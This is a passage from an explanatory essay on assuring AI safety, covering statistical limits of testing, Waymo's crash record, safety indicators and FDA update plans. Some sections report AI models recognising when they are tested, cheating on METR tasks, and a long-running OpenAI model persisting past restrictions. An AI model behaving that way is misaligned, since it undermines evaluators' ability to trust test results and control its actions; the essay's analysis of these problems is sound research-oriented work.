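Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are far less confident that anyone can predict or control what a model will do. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They would use that time to make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover from it.

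Some defences against the misuse of AI do not require anyone to foresee which model will gain which ability. Phishing emails, for example, trick people into revealing passwords. A model asked to write a friendly message to an employee often cannot tell that the sender is a criminal, but email filters and web browsers can stop the attack wherever the text came from. Similarly, monitoring for new diseases and stocks of protective equipment help against a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or a biological attack, whether or not a model was involved.

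Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to improve incident reporting, protect whistleblowers and hire more people who understand AI. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, because many other organisations would then depend on the same models and be exposed to the same flaws. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* agrees, at least in principle, that distributing power widely would let more of the world take part in a "resilience ecosystem".

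The strongest objection is that resilience takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor expect to have that time because adoption is slow, but the attack on Hugging Face did not depend on adoption, and it came before the public or any government could have adapted to such agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the damage was small. Amodei draws the opposite lesson because he expects the next group of agents to be more capable. Who is right depends on whether defenders will improve as quickly as attackers, and one minor attack is too little evidence to settle that.

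The answer probably also varies with the kind of harm. A company that runs its own website can repair a software flaw within hours of discovering it. But a hospital may keep a scanner for ten years after the supplier stops updating its software, and a new vaccine takes months to develop and produce even when everything goes well. Resilience also costs money long before any harm occurs, and hospitals, small firms and public health agencies that had no part in building the models pay most of it.

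## How much confidence testing and operating experience can give

If a developer releases a system to a few people and sees no accident, that is some evidence that the system is safe, but usually weaker evidence than it seems. A short calculation shows how much the developer can learn this way, whether the system is a drug pump or a self-driving car. It also explains why some safety researchers in the early 1990s already doubted that tests alone could prove aircraft software safe.

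### The limit of three over n

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has just seen n uses without a failure wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is where the chance is exactly 5%:

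(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n uses without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the timer in the X-ray example worked in all 300 tests, its failure rate is probably below 1%. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit falls to 0.1%. If a system is worse than the limit, testers who follow this rule will pass it at most one time in 20.

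One failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Repeated tests of nearly the same thing also count for less than they appear to. If a developer asks a chatbot 3,000 questions that are really 30 questions in different words, n may be closer to 30, and the limit closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

The same formula applies to hours of operation. An often-quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends this as reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. To demonstrate this rate by testing, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about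 340,000 years with one unit running day and night, or 340 years with a thousand units.

### Why testing alone cannot reach such targets

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined the possible ways around this and found none that worked. It used a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

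One possible shortcut is to find and fix bugs, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and project the curve forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six corrections. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but the testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

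Testing improves reliability more slowly as it goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini show this effect in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Correcting a fault can also introduce a new one, which may be worse.

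Faster tests help in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could in theory reach their target in about 16 months. A flight control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests at that speed would save no time. Writing several versions of a program and letting them vote does not avoid the problem, because engineers would still have to test for the rare occasions when the versions fail together.

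Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, so engineers can now simulate far more operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this, but they expect the weakest part of the evidence after a billion simulated hours to be the simulator, or the program that decides whether each output was correct. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing somebody will pay for.

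### An even chance of lasting as long again

Users may care more about how long a system will keep working than about an upper limit on its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper addresses this with Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief about an unknown quantity and revises it based on evidence.

Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour. With no other evidence, the observer treats every value of λ as equally plausible. A system with failure rate λ survives a test of t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so a clean test makes high values of λ less believable in that proportion. Scaled so that the total probability is 1, the new belief is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving t more hours is the average of e^(−λt) over that belief:

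P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance is one in 11 for another 10,000 hours and about one in 1,000 for another million.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that total ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, since engineers usually know something about how a system was built. They therefore ask what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the observer must already have put that chance at 46%, so the test raises it by only about four percentage points.

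### How many miles a driverless car needs

Road vehicles are the best case for studying these limits, because people have driven enough miles to establish how often they crash, and driverless fleets now cover long distances too. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula to deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Three divided by that rate is 275 million, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

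Showing that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers takes the fewest miles if nobody dies during the test. If deaths do occur, a fleet would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%. If driverless cars were 20% safer, it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so studying them takes fewer miles. A fleet would need only 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that its rate of reported injuries is no higher than the human rate, although no real fleet is likely to drive that far without an injury.

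These calculations assume that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Under that assumption, Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the conclusion that a developer whose only evidence is accident-free driving has to wait a long time before claiming an acceptable level of safety. The safety of human drivers, the standard for comparison, also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that was safer than the average driver then might not have been in 2013.

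### What the driverless fleets have shown

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, publishes the most detailed record. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller totals in Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

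| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo takes its crash data from reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, whoever was at fault. It takes the human figures from police records for passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing human crashes per mile with crashed Waymo cars per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

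Waymo chose the method, employs the researchers who developed it and benefits from a good result, so its figures need more scrutiny than a neutral body's would. Some of that scrutiny has taken place. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, was peer reviewed. Waymo also publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan said that the consistency between cities strengthens the conclusions, in a comment that Waymo (2026) published with its June update.

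The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which covers about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human-driven miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, very close to Waymo's own figure. For all crashes, the reduction was 68%, but it varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was less data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

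The comparison is open to reasonable criticism. Andrew Hawkins (2026), a transport journalist, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can do better than that average and still be worse than a sober, attentive person. The cities have hardly any snow, and the method does not adjust for the time of day. Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury figure, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

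Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, published by Understanding AI, reviewed 78 crashes that Waymo had reported over seven months, all serious enough to cause an injury or open an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

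The evidence on injuries is good. Even with only three serious crashes, the gap from the 58 expected at the human rate is too large to put down to luck. If the fleet's true rate would produce nine such crashes over this distance, a count of three or fewer would be quite unlikely, and nine would still be a reduction of about 85%. In the smaller cities, a perfect score can mean little. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but average human drivers covering the same distance would be expected to have only about two, and would have a roughly 15% chance of having none.

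Waymo's record does not yet show whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The most serious category combines deaths with serious injuries, so a 95% reduction in that category does not establish the same reduction in deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car over that distance, the 3/n limit would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. One death would raise the limit to about 1.75. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it may be the wrong standard for city streets.

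Cars with far fewer serious crashes will probably also kill fewer people, but this inference depends on how crashes become fatal. A rare software fault at high speed could cause deaths without adding much to the number of injuries. Waymo decides before release whether its cars are safe enough, using a safety case, and later uses their crash record to check that decision.

### When use differs from the test

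Cars are easier to test in some ways because engineers know what counts as a crash, and last month's traffic in Phoenix is a fair guide to next month's. Tests of other AI systems often lack these advantages. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a test predicts reliability only if its cases are statistically representative of actual use, and that different users of the same software can experience very different reliability.

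Suppose a medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 ordinary questions and one in 20 questions from people with several illnesses. If only 1% of the test questions come from such patients, the developer will find that about 0.15% of answers are dangerous. If a hospital then offers the chatbot to elderly patients, and 20% of their questions come from people with several illnesses, the rate will be about 1.1%, or seven times as high, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. A larger test with the same mix of questions would have estimated the 0.15% rate more precisely, but not the rate at the hospital.

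The hospital can correct for this if it knows how its patients' questions differ from the test questions and the developer publishes separate results for each group. Deliberate misuse is harder to correct for. Someone trying to get a dangerous answer will keep rewording the question until something works, so the failure that was rarest in the test may occur most often in use.

### When rare cases carry most of the risk

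Testing is much better at measuring the likelihood of a harm than its severity. A one in 1,000 chance of killing one person and a one in a million chance of killing 1,000 people give the same expected number of deaths. A few thousand trials without a failure are good evidence against the first risk, but ruling out the second with the same confidence would take 3 million, and each trial would have to give the system a real opportunity to fail in that way.

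Many separate rare dangers can also add up. A car might drive perfectly except in ten strange situations, each of which arises once in a billion miles and always kills someone. Together they would cause one death per 100 million miles, close to the human rate. A test of 275 million miles would probably uncover two or three of them. Even if the engineers fixed every fault they found, most of the danger would remain, and the next 275 million miles would make the car look safer than it was.

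Developers can make rare situations more common in tests by using a simulator or a private track. York's AMLAS method does this with its hidden verification data. Developers then have to weight the results by how often each situation occurs on the road, which is often unknown. The tests also leave out situations that nobody has imagined.

### When a model recognises the test

Software, unlike a brake or a valve, can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce their pollution only during the test. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test questions often look artificial and the model sees many of them in training.

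In one experimental training run at OpenAI, the measured rate at which the model recognised that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The true rate may have been higher, because such a measurement can count only recognition that leaves some trace, such as in the model's written reasoning. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently, but its recognition removes the main reason for assuming that it behaves the same way in tests as in use.

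How much this weakens the evidence depends on which tests the model recognises. If it passes all 3,000 tests and the developer discards the 20.6% that it recognised, 2,382 remain, and the 3/n limit rises only from 0.10% to 0.13%. But if the recognised tests include every test in which the model could have done serious harm, the rest provide almost no evidence about serious harm. A developer should therefore report recognition separately for each kind of test, since an overall rate can hide this problem.

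More tests of the same kind do not help, because the model will recognise those too. Developers can instead build tests from real conversations and tasks, as OpenAI did when it replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests it recognised with its behaviour in tests it apparently didn't. A difference indicates a serious problem, but if the behaviour is the same, some doubt remains because the model may have recognised some tests without showing any sign of it.

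### How much depends on the scoring rule

Even a realistic test needs a rule for deciding what counts as a failure. METR, which evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Running the test more times would have made each estimate more precise but would not have brought them closer together.

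The more cautious figure depends on what the developer wants to claim. A company that plans to rely on the model for long, unsupervised projects should use the lower figure, because it has no use for a program that only appears to work. A developer arguing that the model can't do something dangerous should take the higher figure seriously, because cheating is also an ability, and an attacker doesn't care whether the model followed the rules. If a report gives a single number without the scoring rule, neither can tell which figure it is.

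Road tests also raise questions about what to count as a crash. When a trained driver takes over just before a possible collision, the developer has to work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed on its own, a practice Kalra and Paddock describe. The answer depends on the developer's own model of what would have happened. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile an hour. Most human drivers would not call the police about such a bump, so counting every contact would greatly exaggerate how often Waymo's cars crash compared with human drivers.

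### What evidence from design can add

Since testing alone leaves such wide limits, engineers also use what they know about how the system was built. A simple design is easier to check, and a small change to a well-understood product is less likely to bring surprises than a new product. Littlewood and Strigini recommend both but warn against expecting too much from a good development process. If all n earlier projects succeeded, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in 12 chance of failure. The formula also assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful for a frontier model with abilities that its predecessor lacked.

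Analysis can do more for small pieces of ordinary software. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini point out that finding bugs and proving their absence mainly gives evidence that a program might be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a dangerous way. This evidence combines very well with testing. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the X-ray tool's timer is perfect, but don't know how often it would fail if it isn't. After a clean test of t hours, the chance that it fails in the next t hours is at most 2.6%, compared with 50% without the analysis. The 2.6% limit holds for any failure rate an imperfect timer might have.

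Nobody could reasonably be 90% confident that a large neural network is perfect. The method is more useful for the guard around it, which is another reason to write guards in simple software when the task allows. If good evidence still leaves too much doubt, designers can rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs better protection must also have a separate system.

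### Conservative Bayesian methods

The timer example uses a conservative Bayesian method. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an engineer has to say how likely each possible failure rate is, and the answer may depend on details that nobody really knows. In a conservative method, the engineer states only one or two beliefs that they can defend, then calculates the result under the least favorable assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

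For a driverless car, let the target be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose simulations, track tests and analysis of the design have made the engineers 90% confident that the car's true rate is at most a tenth of the target. They claim nothing about the other 10%. In the worst case, the good cars are all exactly at a tenth of the target, and the bad ones are all just above it, where they are hardest to expose by driving. After a distance of m times the average distance between human-caused deaths, with no deaths, the odds that the car meets the target are at least:

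(0.9 × e^(−0.1m)) / (0.1 × e^(−m)) = 9 × e^(0.9m)

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19, which happens when m is about 0.83. The fleet then needs about 76 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. If the engineers had been only 60% confident at the start, the fleet would need about 259 million miles, so the earlier evidence would have reduced the required mileage very little.

With this method, a reviewer knows exactly which belief to challenge. But somebody still has to justify the 90% figure, and engineers who want to release a car may easily feel 90% confident. As with safety cases in general, the number should ideally come from a record of how often such judgements have proved right. That record is now accumulating for cars but hardly exists for frontier models.

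### Staged exposure

Some evidence can only come from real use, which means deciding how many people to expose while collecting it. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough guide. If the only evidence is failure-free operation, doubling a system's total operating time carries a 50% chance of a first failure, while adding a tenth carries about a 9% chance. Each stage of deployment should therefore add little operating time relative to the total so far, at least while a failure could kill someone.

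For cars, Kalra and Paddock similarly recommended pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, together with regulations that officials revise at scheduled reviews as evidence comes in. Waymo's growth shows how quickly this approach can produce evidence. By June 2026 its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, instead of the 12.5 years that Kalra and Paddock calculated for 100 cars, but 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years. Waymo also gathered this evidence by carrying passengers on public streets, so the people on those streets took part in the test.

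Delaying release can also lead to deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that cars released early might improve sooner and so save more people overall, but that a bad crash might turn the public against the whole industry. A regulator can weigh these possibilities because a single crash has a limited number of victims and engineers can learn from it. If a frontier model might help someone start an epidemic, releasing it to a few users first does not necessarily limit the harm that one of them could do. In that case, a staged release is cautious only to the extent that it limits what the model can do and who can use it.

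## Whether assurance can keep up with a changing system

A staged release produces evidence about the version people used. Some developers now replace their models every few weeks, so by the time anyone has enough evidence about a version, customers may be using a different one.

Four things can change: the model, the product around it, the way people use it, and the world. In the X-ray example, the supplier might retrain the model, or the hospital might set the timer to wait longer. The night shift might begin leaving unflagged images until morning. Or a new virus might spread one winter and make many patients' lungs look unlike those in the training images.

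These changes are hard to track because different people know about different ones. The supplier knows when it has altered the model but not what the night shift does, while the hospital may know what the night shift does but not that the model has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on another company's language model, which that company can update without notice. Aircraft software, by contrast, does not change after certification.

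Freezing the model would prevent only one of the four changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of European plans, notes that a fixed model gradually loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measurement conditions change. A hospital that refuses every update keeps the model it tested, but the test results apply less well to its patients each year.

### A model replaced every 28 days

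Suppose a company wants to show that its AI service has a dangerous failure less than once in 100,000 uses. By the 3/n rule, it needs about 300,000 uses without such a failure, which takes 30 days at 10,000 uses a day. If the company replaces the model every 28 days, the count reaches 280,000 and goes back to zero. On the last day of each version, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1.07 in 100,000. A day later, with 10,000 uses of the new version, it can only say that the rate is below 30 in 100,000. Even if the service ran for ten years without a dangerous failure, the company would never have enough evidence to show that the version in use meets the target.

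A busier service collects evidence faster. A service used 100,000 times a day would need only three days, but the version would be used 300,000 times before anyone had shown it to be safe enough. A hospital that reads 100 X-rays a day would need more than eight years for each version.

The company could reach the target sooner if some of its old evidence counted towards the new version. Suppose it keeps half of its accumulated evidence at each replacement. After several replacements, each version starts with the equivalent of nearly 280,000 uses and needs about two days to reach the target. If the company keeps only a fifth, each version starts with the equivalent of about 70,000 uses and needs 23 days. No test directly measures the right fraction, and a company with a launch date has a reason to choose a high one.

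### When old evidence still counts

Reusing evidence after a change is easier to justify one claim at a time. If the supplier replaces the X-ray model, the tests of the timer remain valid, provided the new model cannot crash or slow the computer the timer runs on. But the trial in which the tool flagged 194 of 200 collapsed lungs is evidence only about the old model. Another advantage of checking an AI from outside is that the safety argument can still hold when the AI changes. In Winther and Fredriksen's plant, the argument for the separate safety function never depended on how the AI worked.

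The supplier can check claims about the model itself by running both versions on the same cases. Even if the new model misses only four of the 200 collapsed lungs instead of six, those four may include three that the old model found. The hospital should ask what those three patients have in common, because its staff may have learned to compensate for the old model's mistakes but have no experience of the new ones.

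The comparison works only for behaviour the old test cases can reveal. Lee and colleagues give the example of developers who infer that a language model is safe because two earlier versions ran safely for over a year and the new one matches their scores on safety tests, and warn that such reasoning cannot guarantee future behaviour. OpenAI's long-running model shows why, since it kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had given up. A developer should carry over much less evidence when a model has gained an ability, even if it scores perfectly on the old tests.

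A small change to the product can also affect its safety. In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, a new diagnostic tool is presumed safe because hospitals have used a similar one for two years and only the interface is different. If the new interface displays "no findings" in large green letters, doctors may check those patients less carefully. The evidence about how doctors used the old tool might therefore not apply to the new one, although the evidence about the model still would.

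To sort evidence in this way, engineers need a record of what each piece depends on. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends linking every safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence remains valid. When someone changes the scanner, an engineer can then look up which claims relied on the old one, but only if somebody tells the engineer about the change.

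### Safety performance indicators

Engineers can also look for signs that a claim has stopped being true. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that work without human supervision, requires safety performance indicators for this purpose. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes the standard's extension to trucks.

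*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement and a threshold, both attached to one claim in the safety case. For example, if the safety case claims that a car's camera misses at most 2% of pedestrians, the measured miss rate compared with that limit is an indicator. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to correct the argument. A miss rate of 1% isn't an indicator on its own, because whether it is good enough depends on the car's other sensors. How smoothly the car takes corners is worth measuring for passengers' comfort, but it usually isn't a safety indicator.

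A runtime guard acts on a single output, but an indicator can detect violations that appear only across a whole fleet. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. An incident in the first 10 million kilometres proves little, since a fleet within its limit has roughly a 10% chance of one. Five incidents in 200 million kilometres would be much stronger evidence of a problem, because a fleet within its limit would have five or more only about 5% of the time.

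*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company would use indicators under UL 4600. Engineers first choose indicators that cover the important claims. These include lagging indicators, such as the number of crashes, which record harm that has already happened. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone, so engineers also need leading indicators, such as how often a fail-safe activates unexpectedly, which may give a warning before anyone is hurt.

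The company then collects violations from its fleet and looks for the cause of each. It has to record which version of the system produced the data, or an old version's good record could hide a new version's faults. Depending on the cause, it may correct the safety case, retrain the model or restrict the vehicles. It could make them drive more slowly, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, take the whole fleet off the road. Before releasing an update, engineers must also consider whether the indicators need to change.

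Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, acknowledge that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine, that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all, and that a warning may come too late. They propose monitoring the indicators by looking for accidents that no lower-level indicator warned of beforehand. This is sensible, but it finds a gap in the warnings only after an accident. Their paper argues for using indicators and does not report results from a fleet.

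Indicators take longer to show a change when there are few cases. Suppose the hospital sees 20 collapsed lungs a month and investigates if the X-ray tool misses three or more. At the old miss rate of 3%, this happens in about one month in 50. If an update raises the miss rate to 10%, it still happens in only about one month in three. With a new model every month, the hospital would usually fail to notice that one of them missed three times as many collapsed lungs. Several hospitals could pool their results, but only if they all used the same version.

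### Safety cases linked to live data

Several research groups want such measurements to update the safety case directly. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes an assurance case for an autonomous system with marked places where software can insert new results. The case updates automatically when the output of one verification tool changes, but engineers have to link the results of another tool by hand. During operation, monitors look for violated assumptions, such as a sensor behaving differently than the designers expected, and can reopen the claims that depend on those assumptions. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published work, reports that some teams have linked certification to the automated systems that train and release their models, so that a change in operating conditions triggers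 a new safety evaluation.

A further step is to calculate how much confidence each claim still deserves. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, demonstrate this with software that detects traffic cones around roadworks. Their method divides opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations in favour of the claim and s against it:

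belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then use their judgement to add some uncertainty, because they cannot be sure how good the test data were.

While the car drives, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones the detector missed in each video frame and counts a violation if that share is too high. Each run of frames without violations raises confidence in the claim, while a violation immediately turns some of the belief into disbelief. With an ordinary statistical update, one more missed cone would lower the estimated detection rate only from 95.62% to 95.58%. Herd and Heinemann deliberately give up that statistical interpretation to get a faster warning, so engineers should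 read the result as an alarm level, not the probability that the car is safe.

The demonstration took place in a simulator, which records where every cone is, but a car on a real road usually has no such record. The method also treats successive periods of driving as independent, although ten minutes in the same rain on the same road may be little more than one observation. *CUBICS* (2026), which describes another method for estimating performance in different situations, makes a related criticism of most monitoring. Monitors usually report whether a car has broken a limit, not how likely it is to fail, and the car may be unable to determine for certain whether it is in the "rain" or "night" conditions that the safety case describes.

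Lee and colleagues, who surveyed 112 studies of safety arguments, offer a reusable pattern for updates. Its top claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. To support it, the developer shows that:

- the update followed a formal procedure that allows a return to the old version;
- the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests;
- the live indicators remain within limits fixed in advance;
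- somebody has reviewed and approved the revised safety case.

The comparison with the previous version is the weakest part. A small test can easily miss a real decline in safety, and small declines add up. If each version is 10% more dangerous than the last, a system that changes every 28 days will be about three and a half times as dangerous after a year. Developers should therefore also compare every version with a fixed baseline, such as the one the original safety case covered.

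The paper's case study doesn't test this pattern. It concerns a pilot system for assessing bids for government contracts, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaces one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic bids, human-AI pairs were inconsistent 2.8% of the time and human pairs 3.0%, both below the permitted maximum of 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse.

If the percentages are shares of bids, the difference is less than half a bid, and a sample of 200 is too small to rule out a true rate above 5%. A person and an AI can also agree on the wrong supplier, so consistency does not establish correctness. The comparison took place once. Lee and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring but report none, and they acknowledge that keeping such a safety case up to date for a frontier model would need automation and common standards that do not yet exist.

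### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed legal method for handling updates. It traditionally evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects the device to stay much the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that later changes often require another submission. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

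A plan has three main parts. The description of modifications lists what may change. The modification protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and what results the new version must achieve. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

For the X-ray tool, the maker might ask to retrain the model twice a year on new images from the same types of scanner. It would test each new version on 400 images of collapsed lungs kept out of training, and release that version only if it missed no more than 3% overall and no more than 5% in any age group. In the impact assessment, the maker might consider whether a more sensitive model would flag so many images that urgent patients would again have to wait. The plan would not allow the maker to start using the tool for diagnosis. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks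 for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give a device blanket permission to learn by itself, take on new uses or replace its model.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has been through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and correctly ruling it out. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and compared the two versions within subgroups of patients. This is a good example of justified carry-over because the intended use and the standard stayed the same while the model changed. It shows how a maker can verify an update, but not that patients do better under such plans.

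Few makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The researchers probably counted differently, because if both counts used the same definition, only 15 plans would be left for 2023 and 2025 combined.

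Dabek and colleagues also checked the public records of the 43 plans for four elements, including a plan for notifying users, and found all four in 72% of cases. Of the devices with a notification plan, 70% would announce changes in the labelling or instructions and 30% would contact users directly. A radiologist who has used a tool for two years may never look at its instructions again. The study did not measure whether devices with plans became more accurate or harmed fewer patients.

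Plans for updating a model also don't ensure that anyone notices when its accuracy declines. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after release, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that is not a reportable event. A manufacturer with an excellent update plan might therefore not know when to use it.

The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but not if the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform would also add change control plans to European medical device law. In both systems, the maker has to anticipate the change. That is reasonable when an X-ray model is retrained twice a year, but much harder when a hospital's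 supplier may replace a general-purpose model with one that has unknown new abilities.

### Rules that arrive late

Legislators can be slower than either developers or their reviewers. The EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to begin in August 2026, but a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery.

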